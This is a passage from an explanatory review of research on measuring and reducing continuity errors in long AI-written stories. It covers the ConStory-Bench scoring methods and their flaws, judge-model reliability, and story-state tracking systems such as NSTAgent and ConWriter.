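On the short stories, Gurung and colleagues asked their model only whether there was an error, not where it was. The model could therefore have answered "yes" correctly but for the wrong reason, as with Halvor's bear.

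The leading models of 2026 appear to have no published scores on FlawedFictions. They would very probably beat the 2025 scores, since many of the earlier models' mistakes were simple misreadings. It is harder to guess how much better they would do on the longer stories. Lovering and colleagues found that even the best models they tested missed almost half the inconsistencies in their benchmark of documents. Testing a current model on the 414 short stories would cost little, since they contain only about 300,000 words. But the stories have been public since 2025, and a model trained on them could recognize the altered ones without finding the errors.

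## Counting contradictions across long stories

FlawedFictions tests whether a model can find an error in a short story, while ConStory-Bench has models write stories of about 8,000 to 10,000 words and uses a judge model to count the errors. Li and colleagues released ConStory-Bench in March 2026 with *Lost in Stories*, which also found higher entropy in passages with errors. The paper appeared in July in the Findings of ACL, part of the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference.

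The researchers gathered stories from seven public collections and had o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, turn each one into a writing prompt. After removing near-duplicates and poor prompts, they had 2,000. Of these, 751 give the model only a minimal setup, such as a dog used to table scraps that must go on a strict diet because of chronic pancreatitis. Another 432 provide an opening for the model to complete. In 422, the model gets a fairly complete plot to expand, such as one about a pizza-shop manager in rural Alaska who makes a late delivery and runs into a bull moose. The remaining 395 provide the beginning and ending, and the model writes the middle.

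### Nineteen kinds of error

Li and colleagues sort errors into five categories with 19 subtypes. The examples below come from their instructions to the judge.

| Category | Subtypes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Timeline and plot | Conflicting dates or seasons; conflicting durations; someone in two places at once; effects with no cause; causes that don't fit their effects; abandoned plot elements | Heavy snow falls on a scorching July day |
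| Characterization | False or missing memories; knowledge a character couldn't have; unexplained changes in skill; forgotten abilities | A character claims never to have seen a woman he knows well |
| World-building | Broken rules of the story's world; broken social norms; inconsistent geography | Sarah easily casts three major spells, though a single one is supposed to be draining |
| Factual detail | Changed appearance; changed names; numbers that don't match | Captain Richardson becomes Captain Robinson four paragraphs later |
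| Narrative and style | Shifts in point of view; shifts in tone; shifts in style | Bob slips on a banana peel at a solemn funeral |

Several of these aren't contradictions. A mysterious key that the story never mentions again doesn't conflict with anything, and Bob's fall would suit a black comedy. Li and colleagues also give an example in which a lady in Victorian London takes out an iPhone. That breaks common sense, or at least common knowledge of history, but it would be fine in a story about time travel. The benchmark's totals therefore mix continuity errors with loose ends, anachronisms and questions of taste, though style errors add little to most models' totals.

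### Dorian's eyes

Li and colleagues describe the checker as having four stages. The story about Dorian, whose blue eyes turn emerald, shows what each one does:

1. **Extraction.** The judge, o4-mini, reads the story once for each category, with a list of things to look for. When looking for errors of factual detail, it picks out Dorian's "blue eyes" in paragraph 6 and the twins' "matching emerald eyes" in paragraph 17.
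2. **Pairing.** It compares the passages two at a time and labels each pair consistent or contradictory. These two are contradictory.
3. **Evidence.** It records both quotations and where they are, explains that one character has two eye colours, and labels the error an appearance mismatch.
4. **Report.** It puts all this in a fixed format that a program can count. The quotations let a person look up the lines and check the verdict.

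The first three stages may be less separate than this suggests, because they appear to happen within one response. The public code, in Picrew's *ConStory-Bench* repository, uses one prompt per category to request both quotations, the label and the explanation in a single answer. The verifier in the FlawedFictions tests, by contrast, was a separate call to the model.

### Density and rank

Longer stories have more room for errors, so Li and colleagues divide by length. Their main measure is consistency error density, the number of errors per 10,000 words:

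density of one story = errors / (words / 10,000)

A model's score is the average error density of its stories. Each story has the same weight regardless of length, so an error in a short story raises the score more than an error in a long one. Suppose a model writes a 2,000-word story with one error and a 10,000-word story with none. Their densities are 5 and 0 errors per 10,000 words, so the model's score is 2.5, but its overall error rate is one error in 12,000 words, or 0.83 per 10,000.

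Li and colleagues define the score as the average of the stories' error densities, but their worked example pools the stories instead. It divides six errors by the 32,800 words in five stories to get 1.83 errors per 10,000 words, whereas averaging would give 1.43. The main results also seem to mix the two methods. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has an overall density of 0.520, but its densities for the five categories add up to 0.416, almost exactly its pooled rate. The same is true of most other models, so their category densities can't be read as shares of the overall score.

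Density also can't distinguish a complete story without errors from a fragment without errors. Li and colleagues therefore add a second measure, group relative rank, which starts with a quality score:

quality = words / (1 + errors)

They rank all the models' stories for the same prompt by this score, then average each model's ranks, so a lower average is better. A 9,000-word story with one error scores 4,500, and a 3,000-word story with no errors scores 3,000, so the longer story ranks better. This is reasonable insofar as the prompt asked for at least 8,000 words. But the score combines two faults, stopping early and self-contradiction, so a model can make up for one error by writing twice as much.

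### What counts as one error

Density is defined using the number of errors, but Wan and Chen (2026) report in *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* that the released code counts the error subtypes that occur at least once. If a story changes three characters' eye colours and gets one date wrong, it has four errors, but the code counts two. The count can't exceed 19, the number of subtypes, however many errors a story contains.

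Counting every reported instance can overstate the number of errors, because a judge can report the same error more than once. When Wan and Chen planted contradictions in stories, their judge filed each one under about four subtypes on average. For example, a judge might report a character who is in London on Tuesday and in Paris the same afternoon as a person in two places, a conflicting duration and a geographical error. Counting subtypes removes repeats within a subtype but not across subtypes. Wan and Chen report both measures and consider the subtype count more conservative. For one set of stories, they found 6.2 errors per 10,000 words by subtype and 9.3 by instance.

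### Scores for 33 systems

Li and colleagues tested 33 systems, nearly all from 2024 and 2025, and the table shows nine of them. The pooled density is calculated from the published averages for errors and words. LongWriter-Zero is a model trained to write at length, and DOME is a system that plans a story in an outline and keeps a memory of what it has written.

| System | Density | Pooled density | Errors per story | Average words | Average rank |
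|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with reasoning (August 2025) | 0.113 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 9,050 | 3.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 0.520 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 8,929 | 4.90 |
| GLM-4.6 (September 2025) | 0.528 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 4,949 | 8.45 |
| LongWriter-Zero (2025) | 0.669 | 0.40 | 0.53 | 13,393 | 5.45 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 0.711 | 0.73 | 0.09 | 1,241 | 17.59 |
| DOME (2025) | 1.033 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 8,399 | 6.94 |
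| Kimi K2 (September 2025 version) | 1.300 | 1.05 | 0.34 | 3,227 | 13.32 |
| MiniMax-M1 (June 2025) | 3.447 | 2.64 | 0.38 | 1,442 | 18.07 |
| LongAlign-13B (2024) | 3.664 | 1.23 | 0.20 | 1,624 | 18.88 |

GPT-5 did best by a wide margin. Its 1,990 stories contain about 18 million words, and the checker found roughly 180 errors in them, or one per 100,000 words. Few human novelists are likely to be that consistent, so the checker probably missed many errors.

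LongAlign-13B, MiniMax-M1, DeepSeek-R1 and QwenLong-L1 had densities above 3 errors per 10,000 words. They all wrote fewer than 1,700 words on average, and 91 per cent of LongAlign's stories had fewer than 1,000. A single error in a 500-word story counts as a density of 20, so these scores partly reflect how short the stories are. LongAlign's pooled density, which divides its total errors by its total words, is about a third of its official score.

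Few systems wrote stories as long as the prompts asked for. Only GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, LongWriter-Zero and DOME averaged more than 8,000 words, and GPT-4o never wrote more than 3,000. GPT-4o and GPT-5 both averaged 0.09 errors per story, but GPT-5's stories were seven times as long. The average rank takes length into account but sometimes rewards it too much. For example, DOME ranks ahead of GLM-4.6 although DOME's error density is almost twice as high.

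Most systems made the most errors in factual details and timelines, which account for about 85 per cent of the errors counted in Claude Sonnet 4.5's stories. For 21 of the 33 systems, error density was highest when the prompt supplied only a minimal setup. Claude Sonnet 4.5's density was 0.670 on those prompts and 0.387 when it continued an opening. One possible reason is that a model given fewer details has to invent more of them and keep them all consistent.

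### Longer stories and distant facts

Li and colleagues found that the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to story length for two models. The correlation between length and errors was 0.48 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.97 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. A correlation doesn't measure how fast errors increase, so the lower figure doesn't mean that Claude's errors grew more slowly. Proportional growth means that error density stays about the same as stories get longer. A model with a density of one error per 10,000 words would average one error in a 10,000-word story and one in every five 2,000-word stories.

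Li and colleagues also recorded where each error occurs. For seven subtypes, they give the average positions of the original fact and the passage that contradicts it, and the average distance between the two, all as percentages of the story's length.

| Subtype | Fact | Contradiction | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geography | 20.4 | 39.2 | 31.0 |
| Dates and seasons | 22.6 | 48.9 | 29.7 |
| Characters' memories | 21.8 | 38.2 | 25.4 |
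| Numbers | 23.4 | 40.6 | 23.8 |
| Rules of the world | 23.7 | 39.4 | 23.4 |
| Names | 21.6 | 34.4 | 23.3 |
| Point of view | 13.7 | 12.2 | 4.7 |

In a 9,000-word story, contradictory statements about geography are about 2,800 words apart on average, while a change in point of view happens within about 420 words. An editor could therefore find most point-of-view errors by reading one scene at a time, but would have to remember a line from several scenes earlier to find an error in geography.

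The distances show that the passage labelled as the contradiction sometimes comes before the one labelled as the fact. If the fact always came first, the average distance between them would equal the difference between their average positions. For geography, that difference is only 18.8 points, while the average distance is 31.0. Li and colleagues say that earlier content serves as the standard for judging later content, but the judge evidently didn't always follow that order.

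They conclude that contradictions cluster around the middle of a story, between 40 and 60 per cent of the way through. The averages only weakly support this, since five of the seven are below 40 per cent, and errors spread throughout the story could also produce an average of 40. The errors do seem to occur early. If two passages fell at random places in a story, the later one would be 67 per cent of the way through on average. In this data, the later passage is on average between 40 and 51 per cent of the way through for every subtype except point of view.

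Stories introduce most of their people and places near the beginning, which may explain part of this. The judge may also detect fewer errors late in a long text. Planting errors at known positions and comparing how many the judge finds at each would help separate the two explanations.

The figures for single models are even less reliable. Li and colleagues report that the conflicting passages in GPT-5's stories were 0.8 per cent of the story's length apart for violations of world rules and 22.6 per cent apart for geographical errors. But GPT-5's published rate for world-building errors, which include both types, implies only about five errors in all 1,990 stories.

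### Errors that occur together

Stories with one kind of error were somewhat more likely to have others. Across all the systems, errors of factual detail correlated with errors in characterization (0.30), world-building (0.26) and timeline (0.18). Style errors had almost no correlation with the other kinds. Some models had stronger correlations, such as 0.56 between characterization and factual detail errors for the September 2025 version of Kimi K2.

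Li and colleagues suggest that errors that occur together probably share a cause, such as losing track of a character. That is plausible, but the correlations could have other causes. Longer stories and stories by weaker models have more errors of every kind. The judge can also count one error in two categories. If it lists Dorian's eyes under both factual detail and characterization, the two categories will appear linked even though the model made only one mistake.

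The released code uses a different measure, the probability that a story has one kind of error given that it has another. This is easier to interpret but has to be compared with how common the first kind is across all stories. If 45 per cent of stories with timeline errors also have factual errors, that suggests a link if only 20 per cent of all stories have factual errors, but not if 45 per cent do.

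### A thousand planted errors

To test the checker, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking, an open model, write 200 stories containing 1,000 deliberate errors, 200 in each category. Two professional web novelists studied the categories and then also searched the stories. For each error they found, they had to copy out both passages, choose a label and explain the problem.

| Category | Checker: precision | Checker: recall | Novelists: precision | Novelists: recall |
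|---|---|---|---|---|
| Characterization | 0.960 | 0.605 | 0.891 | 0.242 |
| Factual detail | 0.845 | 0.625 | 0.841 | 0.068 |
| Narrative and style | 0.921 | 0.350 | 0.586 | 0.090 |
| Timeline and plot | 0.816 | 0.600 | 0.463 | 0.203 |
| World-building | 0.912 | 0.570 | 0.686 | 0.090 |
| All | 0.884 | 0.550 | 0.660 | 0.139 |

The checker found 550 of the planted errors and made 72 other reports. Li and colleagues give the novelists' overall recall as 0.171 in the text but 0.139 in their table. By either figure, the checker found at least three times as many errors as a novelist did.

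The comparison shows that the checker beats two hurried readers, but not that it beats a careful editor. Li and colleagues paid the novelists $1.00 per story, and the novelists finished all 200 stories within two days. Even if they worked ten hours a day, they had only six minutes to read each story and write up its errors. At an ordinary pace, six minutes is enough to read about 1,400 words. If the stories were anywhere near 8,000 words long, the novelists must have skimmed them. If the stories were much shorter, the test is weak evidence of how the checker performs on the long stories it was built for.

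The planted errors may also differ from natural ones. A model asked to add a contradiction may make it more obvious than an accidental one, which would inflate recall. But some planted errors may not be real errors. When Ahuja and colleagues had people check the errors planted for FlawedFictions, about 30 per cent of the stories failed. If a similar share of these 1,000 errors were not real, even a perfect checker would have a recall of only about 0.70.

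Precision is the bigger concern because, as with Vera, it would drop on texts with fewer errors. The test stories had five planted errors each, while the stories in the main benchmark had far fewer, at least by the checker's own count. In the test, the 72 reports that matched no planted error came to 0.36 per story. In the benchmark, the checker counted 0.37 errors per story for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If its false alarm rate was the same there as in the test, nearly all the errors it counted for Claude would be false alarms.

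The true rate of false alarms is probably lower than that. Some of the 72 reports may have been real errors that Qwen made by accident, and GPT-5's total of 0.09 shows the checker can't raise 0.36 false alarms in every kind of story. Still, a precision of 0.884 on stories full of errors doesn't mean 88 per cent of the reports in the main results are correct. Someone would have to check a sample of those reports by hand to find out how many are.

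All the main scores also come from a single judge, o4-mini, which is made by the same company as GPT-5. If the two models have trouble with the same kinds of detail, GPT-5 will make errors that o4-mini tends to miss, and GPT-5's score will be too good. Scoring the same stories with another company's model would show whether GPT-5 keeps its lead.

### Flashbacks and other false alarms

Li and colleagues give five examples of contradictions the checker flagged, one for each category. The descriptions of Dorian's eyes clearly contradict each other, but judging by the quoted lines, at least three of the other examples are doubtful.

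In one story, the narrator says that he has been hitch-hiking since he was 21, "a full decade before the millennium turned". He later tells someone that he has been doing it for about six years. The judge's explanation for flagging a contradiction is that he first claimed to have been hitch-hiking for a full decade. But he said only that he started ten years before the millennium, so six years is right if the conversation takes place in about 1996.

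Another narrator plays music beneath the ruins of a forgotten opera house, then recalls a night when the building was "alive with anticipation". The judge reported a contradiction because the opera house can't be both a ruin and full of life. But it could easily have been full of life before it fell into ruin, and "It happened on a night when" is a common way to begin a flashback.

In the third, the narrator calls himself "I" in one sentence and in another says that a cabin trembled under the weight of another character's grief. The judge read the second sentence as third-person narration and reported a change in point of view. First-person narrators often describe other people, so both sentences could come from the same narrator.

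In one example from a separate set of sample errors, John goes to the cinema, tells his colleagues about it the next morning, and mentions that the evening show was crowded. Li and colleagues present this as a timeline error, but the events are consistent. A handful of examples is too few to estimate precision, but a mistake among examples chosen to show the method working is another reason to check the main results by hand.

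The checker can't reliably recognize deliberate contradictions either. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it treats every pair of passages as consistent or contradictory, so it can't tell an error from a surprise ending or from information the author is holding back. The judge's instructions make some allowance by specifying changes "without explanation" or "without narrative justification", but they don't mention lies, dreams or unreliable narrators. Halvor's bluff about the bear could therefore count as an error too, as could a murderer's false alibi in a detective story.

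More detailed instructions might help. While training a model, Wan and Chen used a different judge to score single chapters and told it not to count quoted lies, disputed testimony, dreams, figurative language or established supernatural rules as contradictions. Such a list wouldn't cover everything, but it includes several of the things that misled earlier judges.

Li and colleagues also note that their benchmark covers only English fiction in Western storytelling traditions. A judge that counts every unresolved thread as an abandoned plot element may wrongly flag stories from traditions that leave more threads unresolved.

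### Newer models and a different judge

Li and colleagues last updated their leaderboard in March 2026, and the leading models of late 2026 appear to have no published scores on the benchmark. Other researchers have tested some newer models on parts of it. *ConWriter* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, kept o4-mini as the judge but used only 20 prompts, five of each type, and set a minimum length for each story. The last column is calculated from the densities and word counts.

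| Model | Density at 3,000 words | Density at 12,000 words | Errors behind the 12,000-word score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano (2026) | 0 | 0.079 | 2 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 0.314 | 0.204 | 5 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus (2026) | 0.166 | 0.330 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 1.066 | 0.660 | 16 |

In 20 long stories, GPT-5.4-nano, a small OpenAI model, made two errors and GPT-5 made five, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-V4-Flash made 16, which is better evidence that it is less consistent than GPT-5.4-nano. The effect of length is unclear. Error density rose between 3,000 and 12,000 words for two of the models and fell for the other two, but with so few errors, a small change in the count changes the density a lot.

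Wan and Chen's scores are far higher. They had models write 10,000-word stories in a single attempt from 100 of the minimal-setup prompts, and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a density of 6.2 by subtype, more than nine times its score of 0.660 with o4-mini as the judge. The prompts may explain part of the gap, since DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 1.32 with o4-mini on the five minimal-setup prompts at 12,000 words, but that is still only about a fifth of 6.2. GPT-5.6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, scored 5.4 with Wan and Chen's judge. That would rank it below every 2024 and 2025 system on the original leaderboard, which is hardly believable. Scores from different judges can't be compared, even if both are called errors per 10,000 words.

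The higher counts could mean that DeepSeek-V4-Pro finds more real errors, raises more false alarms, or both. Wan and Chen tested this judge with 120 contradictions planted in stories of various lengths. It reported all 120 and put 119 in the right category. They had made these contradictions explicit and easy to notice, so the result doesn't show how well the judge finds subtle ones. They also planted 24 pairs of consistent statements. The judge reported a quarter of these as the kind of contradiction being tested and flagged 79 per cent in total, usually because the added sentences didn't match the story's style.

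The wording of the instructions also affects the count. Wan and Chen changed the original prompt to make the judge report only errors in chapters after a marker. On 20 stories without a marker, the judge still reported some errors, though no chapter qualified. Putting the marker before the first chapter nearly tripled the number of reports. Wan and Chen checked all the reports from both runs by hand, and the share that were real hardly changed. The run without the marker found about 38 per cent of the confirmed errors, and the run with it found about 91 per cent.

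## Keeping a record of the story while it is written

The checks described so far mostly start with a finished story. By then, a contradiction may have spread to later chapters that build on the wrong fact. A writing system can instead check each passage before writing the next. To do this, it keeps a story state, which is a record, separate from the prose, of characters, past events and plot promises not yet kept. It compares each new passage with this record, repairs or rejects the passage if they conflict, and then updates the record.

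### One chapter of NSTAgent

Wan and Chen built NSTAgent (Narrative State Tracking Agent) to write stories of up to 100,000 words with an ordinary language model and no extra training. The model first plans the story as a list of chapters, each with a title, a description and a target length, and this outline doesn't change afterwards. A 10,000-word story has 10 chapters, and a 100,000-word story has 40.

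One of the stories is about Kaelen, who carries a stone that sings whenever it meets another of six chosen heroes. In the third chapter he meets a hero called Nerys. NSTAgent handles a chapter like this in four steps:

1. **Read the state.** The model receives the user's request, the outline and the current state, but no text from earlier chapters. Here the state includes a promise from the second chapter that the stone will respond to others like Kaelen. If the model needs more detail, it can reread up to three earlier chapters and run up to five searches for short extracts.
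2. **Write.** The model writes the whole chapter. A program counts the words and sends the chapter back if it is more than 20 per cent too long or too short.
3. **Correct.** If the model notices a contradiction, it can replace the faulty wording in this chapter or an earlier one, up to three times. It may not use these corrections to polish the style.
4. **Update the state.** The model records that the stone sang for Nerys and removes the promise, which the chapter has now kept. It also rewrites the entry for any character whose situation has changed.

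A character's entry covers location, goal, relationships, knowledge, possessions and physical or emotional condition. Each new entry overwrites the old one. Past events accumulate, but the model is supposed to add only those that could affect the plot later and that the outline doesn't already mention. If P is the set of past events and F the set of open promises, then

new P = P ∪ {events added}

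new F = (F ∪ {promises added}) \ {promises kept}

At the end of one 110,700-word fantasy novel, the state held 17 characters, 153 past events and 6 open promises. It was about 18,500 words long, a sixth of the novel's length.

Models used the correction step only 0.1 to 2.3 times per story on average, and no separate program compares the finished chapter with the state. NSTAgent therefore works mainly by giving the model recorded facts before it writes, which prevents some errors but detects few.

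### What summaries and graphs lose

A rolling summary is a simpler kind of record. After each chapter, the model rewrites a summary of the story so far. It then writes the next chapter from that summary, but it can drop or change details with each rewrite.

Wan and Chen built a system of this kind, RollSum, and gave it the same outlines as NSTAgent. In RollSum's version of Kaelen's story, the stone sings in the third and fourth chapters. Before the ninth chapter, the summary described the stone as humming and pulsing but never having sung for Kaelen. In the ninth chapter, the stone then sings "for the first time since the Ember-Scar". The summary was 2,644 words long, so Wan and Chen blame repeated paraphrasing rather than a lack of space.

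Dates are especially prone to these errors. In another story, a videotape implants false memories in anyone born after 1990, so birth dates matter to the plot. Daniel's birthday is 14 March 1994 in an early chapter, but 17 October in the summary and then in one of the last chapters. In the last four chapters, the judge model flagged 25 contradictions in the version with the summary and 10 in NSTAgent's version, which restated birth years in its character entries.

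A knowledge graph stores facts as links between two things, such as "Daniel, born in, Newark". This preserves exact values, but a link can't easily record how or why something happened. DOME, one of the systems tested on ConStory-Bench, uses such a graph and retrieves facts by matching the people and things in it. The writing model can't look up other facts, so it may miss a relevant one about someone the match leaves out.

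Using a graph can also require many calls to the language model. In Wan and Chen's tests, DOME made about 3,500 calls for a 10,000-word story, compared with 68 for NSTAgent. But Li, Yang and colleagues, who compared DOME with their own system, ConWriter, counted only about 32 calls per story for DOME with the same language model. The two teams evidently ran very different versions of DOME, so its call counts and scores in either study may be weak evidence about graphs in general.

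Many facts hold only for part of a story. If Daniel is in Newark on Monday and in Boston on Friday, a record that lists both locations without dates appears to contradict itself, and one that keeps only the latest location can't be used to check a flashback to Monday. FactTrack, a 2025 system that Wan and Chen cite, tracks both facts and time in story outlines. With such a record, a checker can limit its comparisons to facts whose periods overlap.

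### Measuring a 100,000-word story

Wan and Chen scored their stories with a modified version of ConStory-Bench's checker, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge. They had noticed that the judge reported too few errors when asked to list every error in a very long text. For an earlier version of NSTAgent, it reported an average of 3.7 contradictions in 20,000-word stories, 6.8 in 50,000-word stories and 9.3 in 100,000-word stories. The number per 10,000 words therefore fell by about half, from 1.78 in the shortest stories to 0.91 in the longest.

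Counting subtypes makes this worse. With at most 19 per story, a 100,000-word story can't score more than 1.9 per 10,000 words.

To compare stories of different lengths, Wan and Chen put a marker before roughly the last 10,000 words. In a 100,000-word story, the marked part is the last 4 of 40 chapters, and in a 10,000-word story it is every chapter. The judge reads the whole story but reports a contradiction only if the later of the two passages comes after the marker. The score is the number of reports divided by the length of the marked part.

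The judge now searches a similar amount of text for errors at every story length, but it may have to connect a line in the last chapter with one 90,000 words earlier. It found the contradictions Wan and Chen planted even when the two statements were 101,000 words apart, though these contradictions were easy to notice. A weaker judge that Wan and Chen had tried found 93 per cent of the planted contradictions in stories of up to 20,000 words but 53 per cent in longer ones.

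This method also leaves about nine-tenths of a 100,000-word novel unscored. The judge searches the whole story only for abandoned plot elements, but their total is still divided by the length of the scored part, which inflates their share as stories get longer. In NSTAgent's stories by GPT-5.6 Luna, they made up 15 per cent of the reports at 10,000 words and 26 per cent at 100,000.

### Results from 10,000 to 100,000 words

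The table shows contradictions reported per 10,000 words, counting every report. Each figure comes from about 100 stories, or 50 at the longest length.

| Story length | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: rolling summary | DeepSeek-V4-Flash: NSTAgent | GPT-5.6 Luna: rolling summary | GPT-5.6 Luna: NSTAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 words | 9.17 | 6.39 | 6.65 | 6.83 |
| 20,000 words | 10.92 | 8.35 | 8.97 | 7.70 |
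| 50,000 words | 11.46 | 8.91 | 9.10 | 7.70 |
| 100,000 words | 11.82 | 7.24 | 9.37 | 7.22 |

With GPT-5.6 Luna, the rolling summary did slightly better than NSTAgent at 10,000 words, though the difference could easily be chance. Wan and Chen suggest that a strong model can keep most of a story that short in an ordinary summary. NSTAgent had fewer errors at every greater length.

Wan and Chen also conclude that NSTAgent's advantage grows as stories get longer. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the gap widened from 1.27 at 20,000 words to 2.15 at 100,000. But the judge often reports one error several times, and when they counted subtypes instead, the gap stayed between 0.74 and 0.88. At 100,000 words, it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the subtype gap was about 1.4 up to 50,000 words and 2.4 at 100,000. The evidence that NSTAgent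 beats a rolling summary on long stories is therefore stronger than the evidence that its lead grows with length.

Wan and Chen also tested NSTAgent with parts removed. On 20,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the full system made 8.35 errors per 10,000 words. The rate rose to 9.40 without the record and to 9.79 without the tools for rereading, searching and correcting. Access to the original text seems to have helped at least as much as the record. Wan and Chen attribute most of the improvement to the record, partly because GPT-5.6 Luna hardly ever searched earlier chapters and still improved on long stories.

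With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, NSTAgent cost $0.17 for a 10,000-word story and $1.32 for a 100,000-word one, about the same as the rolling summary. Without the discount for repeated input, the longer story would have cost $2.28. Writing a 10,000-word story in a single attempt cost $0.02, but only 21 per cent of the model's first attempts came within 20 per cent of the requested length.

No human readers rated the stories, and Wan and Chen's hand check of the judge's reports tested only the effect of the marker. The judge and DeepSeek-V4-Flash come from the same company, which could bias comparisons between the two writing models. This matters less when comparing NSTAgent with the rolling summary, because each pair of scores comes from the same writing model.

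### Why the error rates are so high

When DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote stories in one attempt, it scored about nine times as high with Wan and Chen's judge as it did in tests by Li, Yang and colleagues, who kept the original judge, o4-mini. Since the same model wrote both sets of stories, the prompts and the judge are the likely causes of the difference.

Wan and Chen used only minimal-setup prompts, which explains some of the gap. In Li and colleagues' original results, error density was higher on these prompts than overall, by 29 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 47 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash it was double, but that figure comes from only five stories. The prompts therefore probably account for a factor of 1.3 to 2.

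That leaves a factor of about five to seven to be explained by the judge and its instructions. Neither team ran both judges on the same stories, so these two causes can't be separated.

Better detection alone probably can't explain a factor that large. The original judge, o4-mini, found 55 per cent of planted errors, so a perfect judge would have found 1.8 times as many. If DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extra reports were all real and separate errors, o4-mini must have missed at least 80 per cent of the errors that models make unprompted. That is possible, since natural errors may be subtler than planted ones. But false alarms and repeated reports, which both occurred in the tests with planted statements, probably account for part of the gap.

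### Rules for each scene

ConWriter, built by Li, Yang and colleagues, makes checking compulsory. It writes one scene at a time and keeps two records. The first holds what should stay the same, such as the premise, the rules of the world and the characters' attributes. The second, which it updates after each scene, holds events, relationships, the timeline and unresolved plot threads.

Before writing a scene, ConWriter makes three lists: conditions that must already hold, changes the scene must make, and changes it must not make. Suppose Nora is about to open a safe. She must already have the key, the scene must end with her holding the letter from inside, and she must not learn who wrote it. If the key is at the bottom of a river according to the record, the plan isn't feasible and ConWriter shouldn't prompt the model to write the scene.

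After the model writes a draft, ConWriter adds up the violations:

V = V_before + V_required + V_forbidden + V_other

The last term covers general problems with the timeline, characters, facts, common sense and style. If Nora leaves the letter in the safe and sees the signature, the draft omits one required change and makes one forbidden change, so V is at least 2. ConWriter accepts a scene only if V is 0. Calculating V still requires interpreting prose to decide whether a paragraph meets a condition, and judge models often get this wrong.

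ConWriter also estimates how uncertain the model was about each sentence. It uses token probabilities when available and otherwise a crude substitute based on the variety of words and the amount of punctuation. High uncertainty makes ConWriter check more thoroughly but can't cause a rejection by itself, which is sensible because uncertainty would raise many false alarms if used as a detector.

If a draft fails, the model rewrites the faulty sentences and ConWriter checks the scene again, up to a fixed number of attempts. A scene that still fails goes into neither the record nor the story. This keeps the error from spreading, but it could create a plot hole if a later scene depends on the missing one.

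Li, Yang and colleagues tested ConWriter on 20 prompts. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum of 12,000 words, it cut the error density from 0.66 to 0.33, or from about 16 errors to 8. With Qwen3.5-Plus it also halved the density, but ConWriter's stories were 36 per cent longer than those written directly. Since judges tend to report fewer errors per word in longer texts, some of that improvement may not be real.

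The same problem affects the tests of ConWriter's parts, which used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a minimum of 3,000 words.

| Version | Error density | Average words |
|---|---|---|
| Full ConWriter | 0.13 | 3,643 |
| Without the changing record | 0.75 | 6,738 |
| Without checks on each scene | 0.68 | 7,724 |
| Without uncertainty estimates | 0.55 | 7,616 |

The full version's score comes from one error in 20 stories, while each reduced version made about nine or ten. All three parts seem to help, but the results are too close to show which matters most. The reduced versions also wrote about twice as much, so they differ from the full version in length as well as in the missing part.

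All this checking raised ConWriter's token use to about 496,000 per story with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, eight times that of direct writing. GPT-5 could complete the 3,000-word stories but could not reliably complete the longer ones. After repeated corrections, it either failed to fix the errors or fixed them but missed the required length.

### A ledger for interactive stories

In an interactive story, a player can say or do anything, and the model has to respond without breaking the plot. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (Ma, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can do this, using 100 scenarios based on film synopses. Each scenario starts with a ledger of about 17 facts, such as, in *Iron Man*, that Tony Stark has no electromagnet in his chest. It also has a list of commitments: conditions that must stay true, events that must happen in a certain order, and goals the story has to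 reach.

One model plays a difficult player and another narrates. After each of the narrator's replies, a third model, the auditor, extracts the facts the reply adds or cancels. It then checks whether the reply conflicts with the ledger, the commitments or the player's action, and rechecks any conflict before confirming it. A confirmed conflict ends the game. Otherwise the new facts go into the ledger, and cancelled facts stay there for reference but no longer count.

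The failures take several forms:

- **Contradicting a fact.** In *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, an inflated raft is suddenly flat.
- **Revealing something too early.** In *Toy Story*, the narrator names Buzz Lightyear before Woody has heard of him.
- **Rewriting events.** In *Casino Royale*, the player points out two suspects to security, and the narrator replies that they have vanished without explaining how.
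- **Ignoring the player.** In *Predator*, the player starts a ship's self-destruct sequence and it stops for no stated reason.

GPT-5.2, the best of the six models, completed 20 turns without a conflict in 42 per cent of the scenarios. Contradicted facts were the most common failure, occurring in 40 per cent of GPT-5.2's games and 68 per cent of those narrated by Qwen3-235B. These models are now out of date, but the results show that a model can contradict a record in its own input, since the instructions gave the narrator the current facts on every turn.

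The difficult player was only part of the problem. With a cooperative player, GPT-4o-mini's games lasted twice as long on average, but 56 per cent still had a contradicted fact, compared with 60 per cent with the difficult player. One of the researchers narrated *Iron Man* against the difficult player and reached every plot step in 19 turns without a conflict, while most of the models failed within five. So a person can do the task, though this was only one film and the narrator knew the test well.

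Ma and colleagues also tried HiAgent, a system that adds a memory to GPT-4o-mini. The share of games with broken commitments fell from 26 to 4 per cent, but the share with contradicted facts barely changed, and the share in which the system ignored the player's actions rose from 13 to 38 per cent. They suggest that HiAgent's memory summarized those actions too loosely, which is similar to what happened to Kaelen's stone.

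Human experts reviewed the final results of GPT-4o-mini's 100 games and disputed only four of the reported fact conflicts. All four were borderline cases in which something had changed or a character had learned something.

### Where records fail

A record can't help with details it doesn't include. NSTAgent's instructions for character entries don't mention appearance, so Dorian's blue eyes might never get into the state. In stories of 50,000 words or more by GPT-5.6 Luna, which seldom looked back at earlier chapters, changes in appearance were as common with NSTAgent as with a rolling summary. In 100,000-word stories by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which looked back more often, they were about half as common with NSTAgent.

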